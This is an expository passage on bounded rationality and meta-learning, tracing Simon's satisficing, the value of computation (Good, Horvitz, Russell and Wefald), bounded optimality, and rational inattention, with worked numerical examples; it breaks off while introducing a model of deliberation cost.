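# Bounded rationality as meta-learning: how agents learn how much to compute

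## Deciding how much to think before deciding

Bounded rationality is the study of how people, animals and machines make decisions with limited time, memory and computing power. The economist Herbert Simon started the field in 1955. Economic models at the time mostly assumed that decision-makers find the best available option. Simon wanted a theory of real decision-makers, who often settle for the first option that is good enough, which he called satisficing.

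A boundedly rational agent has to choose what to do and how long to think about it first. A chess player with five minutes left must pick a move and decide how much of that time to spend on it. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, call questions about the thinking itself meta-problems, because they concern how to decide. Solving them is called metareasoning, which means deciding which mental steps to perform and when to stop.

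Thinking about how long to think also takes time. One line of research in psychology and computer science proposes that an agent (anything that makes decisions, whether a person or a program) mostly learns from many earlier decisions which kinds of problem are worth more thought, rather than working it out each time.

### The ideal, and why it costs too much

The classical standard of a good decision starts from expected reward. An action's expected reward is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a bet that pays 10 or 2 with equal chance has an expected reward of 6. According to *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020), most rational models of the mind assume an agent who takes the action with the highest expected reward.

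The agent also needs the right probabilities, and Bayesian inference is the standard way to get them. The agent starts with a prior, which is the set of probabilities it holds before seeing any evidence. It then raises the probability of each hypothesis that predicted the evidence well, lowers the others, and rescales them all so they add up to one.

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a biologist who discovers a new insect species and measures three specimens, at 16, 12 and 15 cm. Suppose that insect species' average lengths have a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals vary around their own species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The three specimens average 14.3 cm, but the Bayesian prediction for the next one is about 13.8 cm, because what the biologist knows about other insects pulls the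 estimate slightly towards 10. If the assumptions hold, no other method scores higher on average across all the species the biologist might meet, where the score is the logarithm of the probability that the method gave to the observed length.

An agent that updates beliefs in this way and then maximises expected reward, with no penalty for computation, is Bayes-optimal. Researchers use this agent as the Bayesian benchmark for evaluating all others.

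The calculation is easy with one unknown quantity but gets harder with more, because the rescaling step requires a sum over every combination of values that the unknowns could take. If each unknown has ten candidate values, three unknowns give 1,000 combinations and ten give ten billion. The work grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, and most everyday decisions involve far more than ten.

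The benchmark also needs a prior. Binz and colleagues mention a model of how people learn the relation between two quantities, whose designers assumed that 98.8% of such relations are linear, 1.1% are quadratic and 0.1% take some other non-linear form. The model worked well, but nobody knows how often these shapes occur in the world. A Bayesian benchmark is optimal for the world it assumes, which may not be the one the person was living in.

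### Computations, policies and heuristics

In this literature, a computation is an internal step, such as recalling, simulating or comparing, that changes the agent's beliefs but not the outside world. For example, a chess player who imagines exchanging queens may come to prefer a different move, even though the board hasn't changed.

Computation uses time, energy and limited capacity, according to *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (2024). Lieder and Griffiths treat lost opportunity as the main drawback, since the seconds and attention that go into one decision are unavailable for the next (and the world may change while the agent deliberates).

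Methods also differ in how much memory they take to store, apart from how much computation they take to run. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that a Rubik's cube solver with the full list of shortest solutions never needs more than 20 moves, but the list is a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet, so they have far less to remember.

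A cognitive policy is a rule for choosing which computation to do next, or when to stop and act, based on what the agent has worked out so far. It can be elaborate, such as "look two moves ahead, and if the best two options are close, look one move further", or simple, such as "never think, take the usual option".

The simplest policies include heuristics, which are decision strategies that ignore some of the available information. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) introduces two of them with the example of choosing which film to watch. Film A has the higher average rating on a website the viewer trusts. Film B has a director the viewer knows and won the Oscar for best picture. The viewer knows from experience that the rating is the best single guide.

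A viewer with a single-cue strategy looks only at the rating and picks A. In the best-known strategy of this type, take-the-best, the viewer goes through the attributes from most to least reliable and decides by the first one that separates the options. A viewer who uses equal weighting counts the points in each film's favour and picks B, which has two to A's one.

Suppose that when each cue distinguishes between two films, the rating points to the better one 90% of the time, the known director 80% and the Oscar 70%. If the cues err independently, the full calculation multiplies their odds. The rating favours A by 9 to 1, while the director (4 to 1) and the Oscar (7 to 3) together favour B by about 9.3 to 1, so B is narrowly the better bet. If the director were only 70% reliable, those two cues would favour B by about 5.4 to 1, and A would be the better bet. Whether a heuristic agrees with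 the full calculation therefore depends on the environment as much as on the heuristic.

The simple rules often do well in practice. Binz and colleagues cite a 1999 comparison on 20 real-world problems in which take-the-best performed as well on average as logistic regression, a statistical method that weighs all the attributes.

### One example in full

Suppose an agent faces a long series of tasks and in each one chooses between options A and B. The reward for A is always 5. The reward for B depends on the type of task. In type 1, it is 10 or 2 with equal chance. In type 2, it is 10 or 6 with equal chance. Before choosing, the agent can think, which reduces its reward by 1 and reveals the reward for B in that task.

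For type 1, an agent that doesn't think should pick B, whose expected reward is 6. If the agent thinks first, it picks B when B is worth 10 and A when B is worth 2, for an average reward of 7.5. Thinking reduces that by 1, to 6.5, which is still more than 6, so the agent should think.

In type 2, B is better than A whatever happens, so the agent picks B whether or not it thinks first. It earns 8 on average without thinking and 7 with thinking, because thinking subtracts 1. Thinking does teach the agent something true about B, but nothing it could learn would change its choice.

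| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average, both types equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 6.5 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Never think | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Think only in type 1 | 6.5 | 8 | 7.25 |

The selective policy wins. An agent that always thinks does worse than one that never does, which may surprise anyone who believes that more thought makes for better decisions. (It does make for better *choices* here. They just aren't worth what they cost.)

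Whether always thinking or never thinking does better depends on how often each type of task comes up. Always thinking does better when more than two thirds of the tasks are type 1. Researchers call the range of tasks and their frequencies the task distribution.

Whether to think also depends on the penalty for thinking. In type 1, knowing B's payoff raises the average reward by 1.5, so thinking is worthwhile at any penalty below that. The value of the computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the penalty, here 0.5. With a penalty of 2, the value would be negative, and the best policy would be never to think.

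Finding the best policy took several paragraphs of arithmetic. An agent that repeated this arithmetic in every task would be doing extra computation, which would reduce its payoff. The selective policy yields only 0.25 more per task than never thinking, so if the arithmetic reduces the payoff by more than that, the agent would do better to skip it. But deciding whether to skip it is another problem of the same kind, and so on without end.

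How, then, could an agent come to know which tasks repay thought without working it out each time?

### Slow learning and fast adaptation

Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to solve this problem directly. They call a way of thinking resource-rational if it achieves the best possible trade-off between reward and the resources it uses. They propose that for most decisions, evolution, childhood development and lifelong learning have already produced a good strategy, often a simple heuristic, that the person only has to apply. They don't expect these strategies to be perfect, because adaptation has limits too, and they say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

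Meta-learning provides a mechanism for this reply. It is usually described as "learning to learn", and Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, traces its long history in psychology and cognitive science. In the 1940s, for instance, the psychologist Harry Harlow found that monkeys got better at learning new problems after enough practice on problems with the same structure.

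Meta-learning involves learning at two speeds. Slow learning runs across many tasks and sets the agent's parameters, the adjustable quantities that govern its behaviour (in a neural network, the connection strengths). Fast adaptation happens within a single task, with those parameters fixed. Griffiths compares slow learning to evolution, which tunes a species to its environments, and fast adaptation to what one animal learns in its lifetime.

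In the two-task example, the parameters could be just two habits, one for each type of task. Suppose the agent tries thinking on some type 1 tasks and not thinking on others, and keeps a running average of the reward from each. Single results are very noisy. Thinking brings 9 or 4 after the penalty for thinking, and not thinking brings 10 or 2, while the true averages differ by only half a point. The agent would need roughly 350 tries of each on type 1 tasks, and about 30 of each on type 2 tasks, before the gap between the averages reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for a reliable difference.

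The agent forms these habits slowly, over hundreds of tasks. Once they are in place, it adapts fast. It recognises a type 1 task, thinks, finds that B is worth only 2 today and takes A. It doesn't calculate the value of thinking, because it can apply what it learned from earlier tasks with very little computation.

The agent does need a way to tell the types apart with little computation, and it needs to have practised on the right mixture of tasks. An agent that had practised only on type 2 tasks would correctly learn never to think. If it then faced type 1 tasks and still didn't think, it would lose half a point on each one.

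Metareasoning and meta-learning are easy to confuse. In *Doing more with less*, Griffiths, Callaway and colleagues define metareasoning as deciding how to allocate computational resources, and meta-learning as modelling the learning environment to make better use of limited experience. Oh and Gobet distinguish them by scope, with metareasoning managing time and effort within a task and meta-learning improving learning across tasks.

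Metareasoning and meta-learning can each happen without the other. Someone who works through the table above with pencil and paper is metareasoning but hasn't meta-learned anything. A biologist who has measured hundreds of species has meta-learned a prior, so she can guess the length of a new insect without considering how much to think about it. The two combine when an agent learns a cognitive policy across tasks, that is, when it learns from experience how much to compute.

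### The learned policy and its rivals

Researchers judge a learned policy by comparing it with the Bayesian benchmark and with fixed heuristics. In the two-task example, the Bayesian benchmark incurs no penalty for thinking, so it always chooses using B's actual value and earns 7.5 in type 1 and 8 in type 2, or 7.75 on average. The fixed heuristic "take B without thinking" earns 7, and a fully trained selective policy earns 7.25.

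The half point between 7.75 and 7.25 is what the agent loses by thinking in half of the tasks. No agent that loses points by thinking could avoid this, so the gap isn't evidence of irrationality. An agent that earned 7 could do better, unless thinking reduced its score by more than the observer assumed. If thinking took 2 points off the score each time, the fixed heuristic would be the best policy, and a learner would converge on it. Judging whether someone thinks too little therefore requires an independent estimate of how much they lose by thinking, which is often the hardest thing to measure.

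*Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (Khosravi, Kleiman-Weiner and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) describes an experiment that makes the comparison with human participants. Participants chose among three fictitious airlines for several flights on each of a series of routes, and saw after each flight whether it was on time or late. Each airline had its own overall tendency to be on time, but its punctuality varied by route. Participants could therefore learn which airline was best on the current route (the fast part) and what to expect of each airline on a new route (the slow part).

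On later routes, participants started with better airlines and chose the best one more often. The researchers then tested which model best predicted the individual choices. One model planned optimally within each route but carried nothing over to the next. The full Bayesian benchmark carried over all of its uncertainty about the airlines and planned with it. A family of bounded models fell between these two, replacing the full uncertainty with a small number of random draws from it.

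The model with a single draw fitted best. In this model, a traveller starts a new route with one plausible guess about how each airline generally performs and plans as if that guess were true. With more draws, the model behaved more like the Bayesian benchmark and less like the participants, and more of the participants' behaviour had to be treated as random error. The single-draw model also fitted better than simpler rules that carried information about each airline from route to route without learning its general tendency.

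People in this experiment transferred what they had learned, but more coarsely than the benchmark would. This coarseness looks like a way of using less computation, but the experiment can't show that participants had *learned* to do this, because the researchers set the number of draws in each model.

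## Putting a value on each computation, 1955 to 1995

In the economic theory that Simon criticised in 1955, a decision-maker called "economic man" works out which option is best without using any time or effort. He knows every option, every outcome each option could lead to, and the probability and worth of each outcome.

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) listed what the classical theory of rational choice demands of a person. The person must attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, which leaves no room for surprises. They must be able to rank any two outcomes, even when one job has the better salary and another the better climate. They also need a definite probability for each outcome. Simon found no evidence that people do these calculations when a choice is at all complex.

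Simon's alternative, satisficing, works as a stopping rule. The decision-maker sets an aspiration level, the lowest payoff that counts as satisfactory, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it, ignoring the rest. The decision-maker only has to judge whether each option is satisfactory.

This can save an enormous amount of work. Simon tried a version of the method on two chess positions from the middle of a game, where eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ sequences. By looking only for a move that led to a clearly won position, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play for each.

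In another of Simon's examples, a house seller regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. An economist might object that any sensible seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000, but the seller may never get to choose between those two prices.

Suppose the seller has three days and receives one offer each day, which is equally likely to be $12,000, $16,000 or $20,000. On the third day the seller must take whatever is offered. A seller who takes the first offer gets $16,000 on average. A satisficer who holds out for at least $15,000 averages about $17,780, and the best possible rule averages about $18,220. The satisficer therefore gets four fifths of the possible improvement over taking the first offer, without calculating any probabilities.

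The result depends heavily on the aspiration level. With an aspiration level of $19,000, this seller would match the best possible rule. With $25,000, the seller would refuse every offer until the last day and again average $16,000. In an appendix, Simon showed that the optimal aspiration level for each day equals the expected sale price if the house stays unsold that day and the seller prices optimally from then on. To calculate it, the seller needs almost complete information about the probabilities of all future offers.

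Simon thought that real sellers start with a high price and adjust it in response to the offers they receive. More generally, he suggested that aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. A persistent decision-maker may also look for new options before settling for less.

In a companion paper the following year, Simon compared economists' models with psychologists' learning theories, which assume much simpler mechanisms of choice. In the few situations where both made predictions, the learning theories fitted the observed behaviour rather better. Simon concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice, but in general they don't optimise.

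Simon wrote that if payoffs and the cost of finding options were in the same unit, one could calculate how long a decision-maker should keep searching. He set the idea aside because a real organism generally doesn't know these costs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term now covers a wide range of descriptive, normative and prescriptive accounts. One of them grew out of the calculation Simon set aside.

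### Charging for deliberation

In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard published a theory of the value of information, in which information is worth as much as it is expected to improve a decision. James Matheson applied the idea to computation in 1968, since a calculation can change a choice as a measurement can. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the theory of the value of computation to Matheson and to the statistician I. J. Good, who independently proposed in 1968 using the idea to control a chess program's search.

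Good later distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type I is the classical kind, which maximises expected reward and ignores the effort of doing so. Type II is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", in the words that Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), quote from Good. (The names have nothing to do with the type 1 and type 2 tasks of the earlier example.)

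The idea became practical in the 1980s, when engineers were building programs to advise doctors. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) describes an automated system in intensive care that must decide whether to start a costly treatment for a patient whose breathing symptoms are changing rapidly. The system estimates the probability of the underlying condition by random simulation. Running the simulation longer makes the estimate more precise, but the patient is gasping for breath in the meantime.

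Horvitz separates the value of an answer from the harm done by waiting for it. A physician specifies in advance how quickly an answer loses value in a given situation, and the system multiplies the value of its current answer by the resulting discount factor. The product rises at first, because precision improves quickly, and later falls, because the loss from delay outweighs the gain in precision. The system should stop at the peak, even though more computation would make the answer more precise.

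The system can also choose between methods. It could leave the less important connections out of its medical model, which gives a rough answer sooner, but that answer improves less in the long run. Or it could apply a stored default rule, which gives an answer almost immediately, but that answer doesn't improve.

Some invented numbers show how the choice depends on urgency. Suppose a perfect answer is worth 1 at the start. Simulation closes 63% of the remaining gap to a perfect answer each minute. The simplified model approaches its ceiling five times as fast, but that ceiling is only 0.6. The default rule immediately gives an answer worth 0.3. The table shows the value of each method if the system stops it at the best moment.

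| | Answers lose about 10% of their value a minute | 63% a minute | 86% a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Simplified model | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Default rule | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When answers lose value slowly, the system should simulate for about 2.4 minutes. When they lose 63% of their value a minute, it should run the simplified model for about 21 seconds, and at 86% it should apply the default rule immediately. So, as Horvitz points out, a strict Bayesian will sometimes prefer a heuristic when delay reduces the value of an answer.

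### The formula

Horvitz's system chooses between whole methods and decides how long to run them. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published a theory at a finer grain, in which the agent evaluates each computation separately. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their definition, which counts the benefits and costs of any later computations along with those of the first. In symbols:

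VOC(c, b) = E[ M(b\*) − K ] − M(b)

- c is the computation under consideration, and b is what the agent believes now.
- M(b) is the expected reward of the action that looks best given b.
- b\* is what the agent will believe when it stops thinking, if it performs c first and then chooses every later computation as well as possible.
- K is the total cost of c and those later computations.
- E means the average over everything the computations might reveal, weighted by how probable each result is given b.

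The agent performs the computation with the highest value, updates its beliefs, and repeats. When no computation has a positive value, it stops and takes the action that looks best. Later researchers formally model this as a metalevel decision process, in which beliefs are the states and computations are the actions.

In the two-task example, thinking is the only computation, so K is 1. For type 1 tasks, M(b) is 6 and M(b\*) averages 7.5, which gives the value of 0.5 found earlier. For type 2 tasks, both are 8 because thinking can't change the choice, so the value is −1.

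The value of thinking about one option also depends on the other options. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options. The first is equally likely to be worth 1.5 or −1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 1.75 or 0.25, and the third has a known value. The agent can find out the exact value of the first or the second, but each check subtracts 0.2 from its payoff.

If the third option is worth −2, the agent would take the second, which is worth 1 on average. If it inspects the first option, half the time it finds 1.5 and gains 0.5 by switching, for an average gain of 0.25. Inspecting the second gains nothing by itself, because even at 0.25 the second option beats the first one's average of 0. If the third option is instead worth 1, inspecting the first still gains 0.25, but inspecting the second gains 0.375, because the agent can take the third if the second turns out badly.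 Allowing for later inspections doesn't reverse either ranking. Changing only the third option's value therefore changes which of the other two is better to inspect.

An agent therefore can't give each option a fixed score for how much it deserves thought. Such scores exist for certain bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. But a gambler who tries a bad machine loses money, while imagining a bad move takes no more computation than imagining a good one. The gambler also never stops to make a final choice. Hay and colleagues argue that search programs built on bandit methods spend too little effort on options that currently look poor.

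### Looking one step ahead

The formula is hard to use, because b\* and K depend on every computation that might follow. Russell and Wefald simplified it. CogSci Summaries, a website with notes on their paper, separates two simplifications. The "meta-greedy" one is to consider one computation at a time, and the "single-step" one is to assume that the agent acts straight after it. Together they give a much easier formula:

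VOC₁(c, b) = E[ M(b′) ] − M(b) − k

Here b′ is what the agent believes after running only c, and k is the cost of c. The agent no longer has to consider which computations it might run later.

It can go badly wrong for that reason. Suppose option A is worth 7. Option B is the sum of two hidden parts, each equally likely to be 0 or 4, so B is worth 4 on average. The agent can look at either part, and each look subtracts 0.05 from its payoff.

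If the agent looks at one part and finds 4, B's expected reward rises to 6, which is still less than 7. If it finds 0, B's expected reward falls to 2. The agent takes A in both cases, so by the one-step formula the look is worth 7 − 7 − 0.05 = −0.05. An agent that follows the formula therefore always takes A without looking.

Yet B is worth 8 a quarter of the time, and the agent would gain 1 by knowing it. To find out, the agent has to see both parts:

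| Plan | Average reward | Average cost of looking | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A without looking | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Look at one part, then choose | 7 | 0.05 | 6.95 |
| Look at both parts | 7.25 | 0.10 | 7.15 |
| Look at one part, and at the other only if the first is 4 | 7.25 | 0.075 | 7.175 |

The last plan is best, and it is better than not looking as long as each look reduces the payoff by less than about 0.167. The agent never takes the first look, although if it had already seen one good part, a second look would be worth 7.5 − 7 − 0.05 = 0.45 by the one-step formula, and it would continue.

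Hay and colleagues prove that whenever an agent would compute under the one-step rule, it would also compute under the optimal policy. The one-step rule can still make the agent stop too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change the agent's choice. In their simulations with 25 options, the rule's performance stopped improving as the penalty for each computation shrank, because the agent quickly reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

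They propose a better approximation, the "blinkered" policy, for cases where each computation concerns only one option. The agent considers any number of further computations, but only about one option at a time. In the example with two hidden parts, both looks concern B, so a blinkered agent would find the best plan. In the simulations, the blinkered policy clearly outperformed every other policy tested, including the one-step rule.

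On average, an agent's computations should cost no more than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues show that the expected number of computations is at most the value of knowing everything, divided by the cost of one computation. In the example with two parts, the limit is 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 looks, and the best plan uses an average of 1.5.

But this isn't true in every case. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and the other is equally likely to have a success rate of one third or two thirds. The agent can simulate the uncertain option, but each simulation slightly reduces its final reward. A simulated success and a simulated failure cancel out as evidence, and if the reduction is small enough, the best policy is to keep simulating until there are two more successes than failures, or two more failures than successes. If successes and failures keep alternating, the agent never stops.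 It can lose more reward to simulation than was ever at stake, even though each simulation was worth running at the time. Very long runs are extremely rare, and the optimal policy eventually stops with probability one.

### The regress objection

The endless series of decisions about how much to think, which came up in the two-task example, is the basis of the regress objection.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) describe an infinite regress in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. A perfectly rational agent picks the policy π with the highest utility U(π). An agent that accounts for computation picks the policy with the highest U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is a penalty for the computation needed to evaluate that policy. But this difference is itself a function of π, U′(π), and the agent has not accounted for the effort of maximising it. If it subtracts a penalty for that effort too,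 it gets a third function to maximise, and so on.

They add that the problem at the higher level is typically harder than the one below it. For example, suppose B in the example with hidden parts has 20 parts instead of two, all with different possible values. Without metareasoning, the agent can look at all 20, add them up and compare the total with A. To plan the best order of looking, it has to consider every state of knowledge it might reach. Each part can be unseen, good or bad, so there are 3²⁰ states, or about 3.5 billion.

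An endless series of planning levels can still take a modest amount of effort in total. If planning at each level took a tenth of the effort of the level below, all the planning together would add only about 11% to the effort of the original decision. The total would grow without limit if the effort stayed the same or increased from one level to the next.

Economists had met the same problem, which John Conlisk described in a 1996 survey of bounded rationality. In 1999, Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd took it as a reason to give up on optimisation as a description of the mind. They argued that a person who stopped searching exactly when the costs began to exceed the benefits could need more knowledge and calculation than a person with no limits. They proposed studying simple heuristics with simple stopping rules, which work when they suit the environment. Their proposal returns to satisficing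 and again raises the question of where good aspiration levels come from.

In 1991 the economist Barton Lipman showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, the endless series of problems has a limit, so a theorist can describe the agent as choosing optimally when all the levels are taken together. Optimisation therefore remains a consistent way to describe behaviour. An engineer also needs a procedure the agent can use to reach the limit, which Lipman's result doesn't provide.

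Horvitz had already given a practical reply in a footnote, saying that experience or rules of thumb would have to limit the effort spent at the higher level, because otherwise the analysis would never end. That works, but a limit set by a rule of thumb isn't optimal, so the system no longer has the kind of rationality that Good defined.

Ortega and colleagues conclude that no agent can fully grasp its own resources for deliberation. They don't deny that agents can usefully reason about their own thinking. They deny that this solves the formal problem. In their alternative, the agent simply tries to maximise its utility until something interrupts it at a moment it couldn't foresee. To an outside observer, the result looks like a deliberate trade between utility and cost, even though the agent never calculated one. (They build a model on this that measures the cost in units of information.)

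### From choosing thoughts to designing programs

Russell and Subramanian respond by changing what the theory optimises. They accept that full metareasoning is seldom useful, because it takes time and the higher-level problem is often harder than the original one. They attribute this problem to Good's focus on single decisions. An agent that must deliberate as well as possible on one occasion can never justify deliberation that is merely decent, but a designer choosing a program for a lifetime of decisions can, because a quick rule that is sometimes wrong may do best overall.

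They start with a machine M, which can run only a limited set of programs, L(M). The machine faces a range of environments **E**, each with a known probability. V(l, M, **E**) is the average reward that program l earns when M runs it in those environments. A program is bounded-optimal if it earns the most:

l_opt = the program l in L(M) for which V(l, M, **E**) is highest

A bounded-optimal agent runs a program that performs at least as well as any other program its machine can run. The machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be the best, and the standard can always be met. Perfect rationality instead requires maximising over every imaginable way of acting, including ways that no program could carry out in time.

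A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves, but it would run out of time before it finished searching. Russell and Subramanian imagine a tournament computer with eight megabytes of memory, or 2²⁶ bits, which can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67,108,864 different programs. At least one of these must score best under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

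The definition subtracts nothing for individual computations. V already includes any loss from thinking too long, such as a lost game or a delayed reward, and the machine's speed and memory limit which programs are in L(M). In the two-task example, a machine with room for two habits can run four programs, and the bounded-optimal one thinks only in type 1 tasks. A smaller machine has room for only one habit, which applies to every task, so it can only think always or never, and its bounded-optimal program never thinks. An observer who didn't know about the memory limit might mistake this for an unwillingness to think.

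Game theorists use both ways of representing limits. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) contrasts a line of research begun by Ariel Rubinstein, which charges players for computation, with one begun by Abraham Neyman, which limits how much they can do. Such limits can change a game's equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. If players with unlimited computation know how many rounds they will play, betrayal is the only equilibrium. Neyman showed that a largely cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple machines whose memory is small relative to the number of rounds.

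### A provably optimal mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian also construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple kind of machine. Their example is a mail sorter that reads postcodes with neural networks, where larger networks are slower but more accurate. The sorter jams if it hasn't read or rejected a letter when the next one arrives. It receives a warning of the next arrival and can then use its best answer so far.

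The best program depends on the kind of time pressure. With a known deadline, the machine should run the most accurate network that will finish in time. If each second carries a fixed penalty, it should run the network whose accuracy minus total time penalty is highest. If the deadline is unpredictable, the best program may be a sequence that runs a small network first and then larger ones, so that some answer is ready whenever the next letter arrives.

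In their simulation the designer could choose from 40 networks. When letters arrived every ten seconds on average, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. The advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable. The result resembles what Horvitz found in intensive care, where a quick default came first and more careful methods followed if time allowed. But here the machine doesn't reason about its own reasoning, because the designer has done that in advance.

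These proofs cover only very simple programs. Strict bounded optimality is also fragile, since a slightly faster machine may have an entirely different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has it on machine M if there are two numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n greater than n₀,

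V\*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, **E**)

Here kM is the machine M made k times faster, or given k times the memory, and V\* is the program's reward in the worst environment of complexity n. Once problems are complex enough, the program must do at least as well as any rival when it has k times the speed or memory, where k doesn't depend on the rival or on how complex the problem is. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors in running time when they judge ordinary algorithms.

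The looser standard makes it possible to build a program for agents that don't know their deadline. The program runs a good solution for a one-second deadline, then one for two seconds, then four, then eight, and so on, keeping the best answer so far. Restarting wastes time, and so does being interrupted just before a longer attempt finishes, but the total waste is limited because the deadlines double. If each solution is optimal for its deadline, a machine four times as fast makes up for the lost time, whatever the actual deadline is.

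### Who pays for the design

Bounded optimality stops the regress inside the agent, which runs its program without evaluating whether to run another. But a designer has to find that program, and the definition doesn't account for the effort of searching L(M). The designer faces a new form of Good's question, which is how long to keep looking for a better design. The designer also has to know which environments the agent will meet and how often.

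The move still helps, because the agent can use one design for many decisions. If the agent in the two-task example learns its habits by trial, then by the earlier estimate of learning time it loses half a point on about 350 type 1 tasks and a full point on about 30 type 2 tasks. That is about 205 points fewer than an agent that had the right habits from the start. An agent that faces only 100 tasks would never finish learning, but over 10,000 tasks the loss averages 0.02 points a task, far less than the 0.25 by which the selective policy beats never thinking.

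Russell and Subramanian prove a result of this kind for machines like the mail sorter. A learning algorithm observes training episodes, finds a decision rule for each running time and estimates how good each rule is. If every rule is within ε of the best possible for its running time, and every estimate of quality is within ε_q of the truth, then a program built from these rules earns at most ε + 2ε_q less than the bounded-optimal one. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may both underrate the best sequence and overrate a worse one.

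In this theorem, the learning happens outside the agent, and the computation it takes is not counted. The designer already knows how long each rule takes and how the deadlines vary. Russell and Subramanian regard agents that do their own learning as one of the most interesting open questions. If such an agent's program is too small to hold a design that works everywhere, it may never settle on one and instead have to keep rewriting itself as its circumstances change.

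Later authors, such as Lieder and Griffiths, replaced the designer with slow learning or evolution, so that an agent doesn't have to reason about its own reasoning, level after level, during a decision. This answers the regress objection well for a single choice, but it doesn't show that the resulting strategies are optimal. Evolution and learning can stop at a design that is better than similar ones even when a very different design would be better still, and they fit an agent to past environments. Experiments would have to test whether they came close to the best trade-off.

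Russell went back to optimal metareasoning in the 2012 paper with Hay and colleagues, which includes a case where the higher-level problem is small. An agent chooses between an option with a known value and one with an unknown success rate, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each simulation of the uncertain option subtracts c from the agent's payoff. The best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations. When c = 0.01, that means at most 22 simulations, and the agent has only 276 possible tallies of successes and failures to plan for. When c = 0.001, it may run up to 247 simulations and has over 30,000 tallies.

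Planning is therefore practical when the penalty per computation, c, is large, but the number of cases grows roughly with the square of 1/c as c shrinks. Hay and colleagues recommend exact solutions for resource-intensive simulations and critical decisions, and use approximations for harder problems. With 10,000 simulations per move on a small Go board, a program that chose which first moves to simulate by estimating the value of the information won 64% of its games against the standard bandit method.

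Hay and colleagues applied this only to the first move of each imagined line of play. For later moves they had nothing better than the bandit method, and they called extending the theory to whole search trees a more ambitious goal. The program also needed a penalty for each simulation to determine when to stop. They chose the penalty by trying different values, with 1,000 games for each, and wrote that it was unclear whether anyone could accurately estimate its true value.

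## Measuring the cost of a decision in bits, since 2003

Hay and colleagues penalized their Go program for each simulation and had to find a suitable penalty by trial and error. This is harder to do for people, because nobody can list the mental steps behind an ordinary decision. Another method needs no such list, because it penalizes the agent for how much information about its situation affects what it does, however the agent processes that information.

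A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a shopkeeper's costs rise or fall each week with equal chance, and she should move her price in the same direction. Her prices contain one bit of information about her costs if she always gets it right, only 0.19 bits if she gets it right three weeks in four, and none if she guesses. This quantity, called mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing (the price) reduces uncertainty about another (the costs).

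### Rational inattention

Engineers use mutual information to calculate how much a telephone line or radio link can transmit. The economist Christopher Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, applied the same limit to people. In his theory, what a person observes can affect their actions only through a channel of finite capacity. Sims showed that this limit can have much the same effect as noisy data, or as a cost of changing one's plans.

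In rational inattention theory, people can choose what to attend to. In the version that *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) treats as standard, they can take in any information they like, but each unit lowers their utility by a fixed amount. Theorists often measure information in nats, which are based on natural logarithms and equal about 1.44 bits each.

One of their examples is a manager who sets a price without knowing the ideal one exactly. Suppose she loses the square of the gap between the two prices, and each nat of information costs her 2. If the ideal price is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, she does best to move her price, on average, by 75% of any change in the ideal price. If the standard deviation is 1, the information isn't worth its cost, and she keeps her price fixed.

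The theory describes people as if they had worked out the best way to use their attention. Maćkowiak and colleagues, like Lieder and Griffiths, suggest that people reuse strategies they already have, and so expect the theory to fit repeated decisions best. Drivers, for instance, know where to look for traffic signs but are much less likely to look in the right place when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins.

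### A price for departing from the default

Ortega and colleagues developed a general model of this kind. Their agent starts with a default policy Q, which gives the probability that it would choose each option without deliberating. Deliberation changes these probabilities to P. The agent incurs a penalty that depends on how large this change is, so the model has to include a way to measure it.

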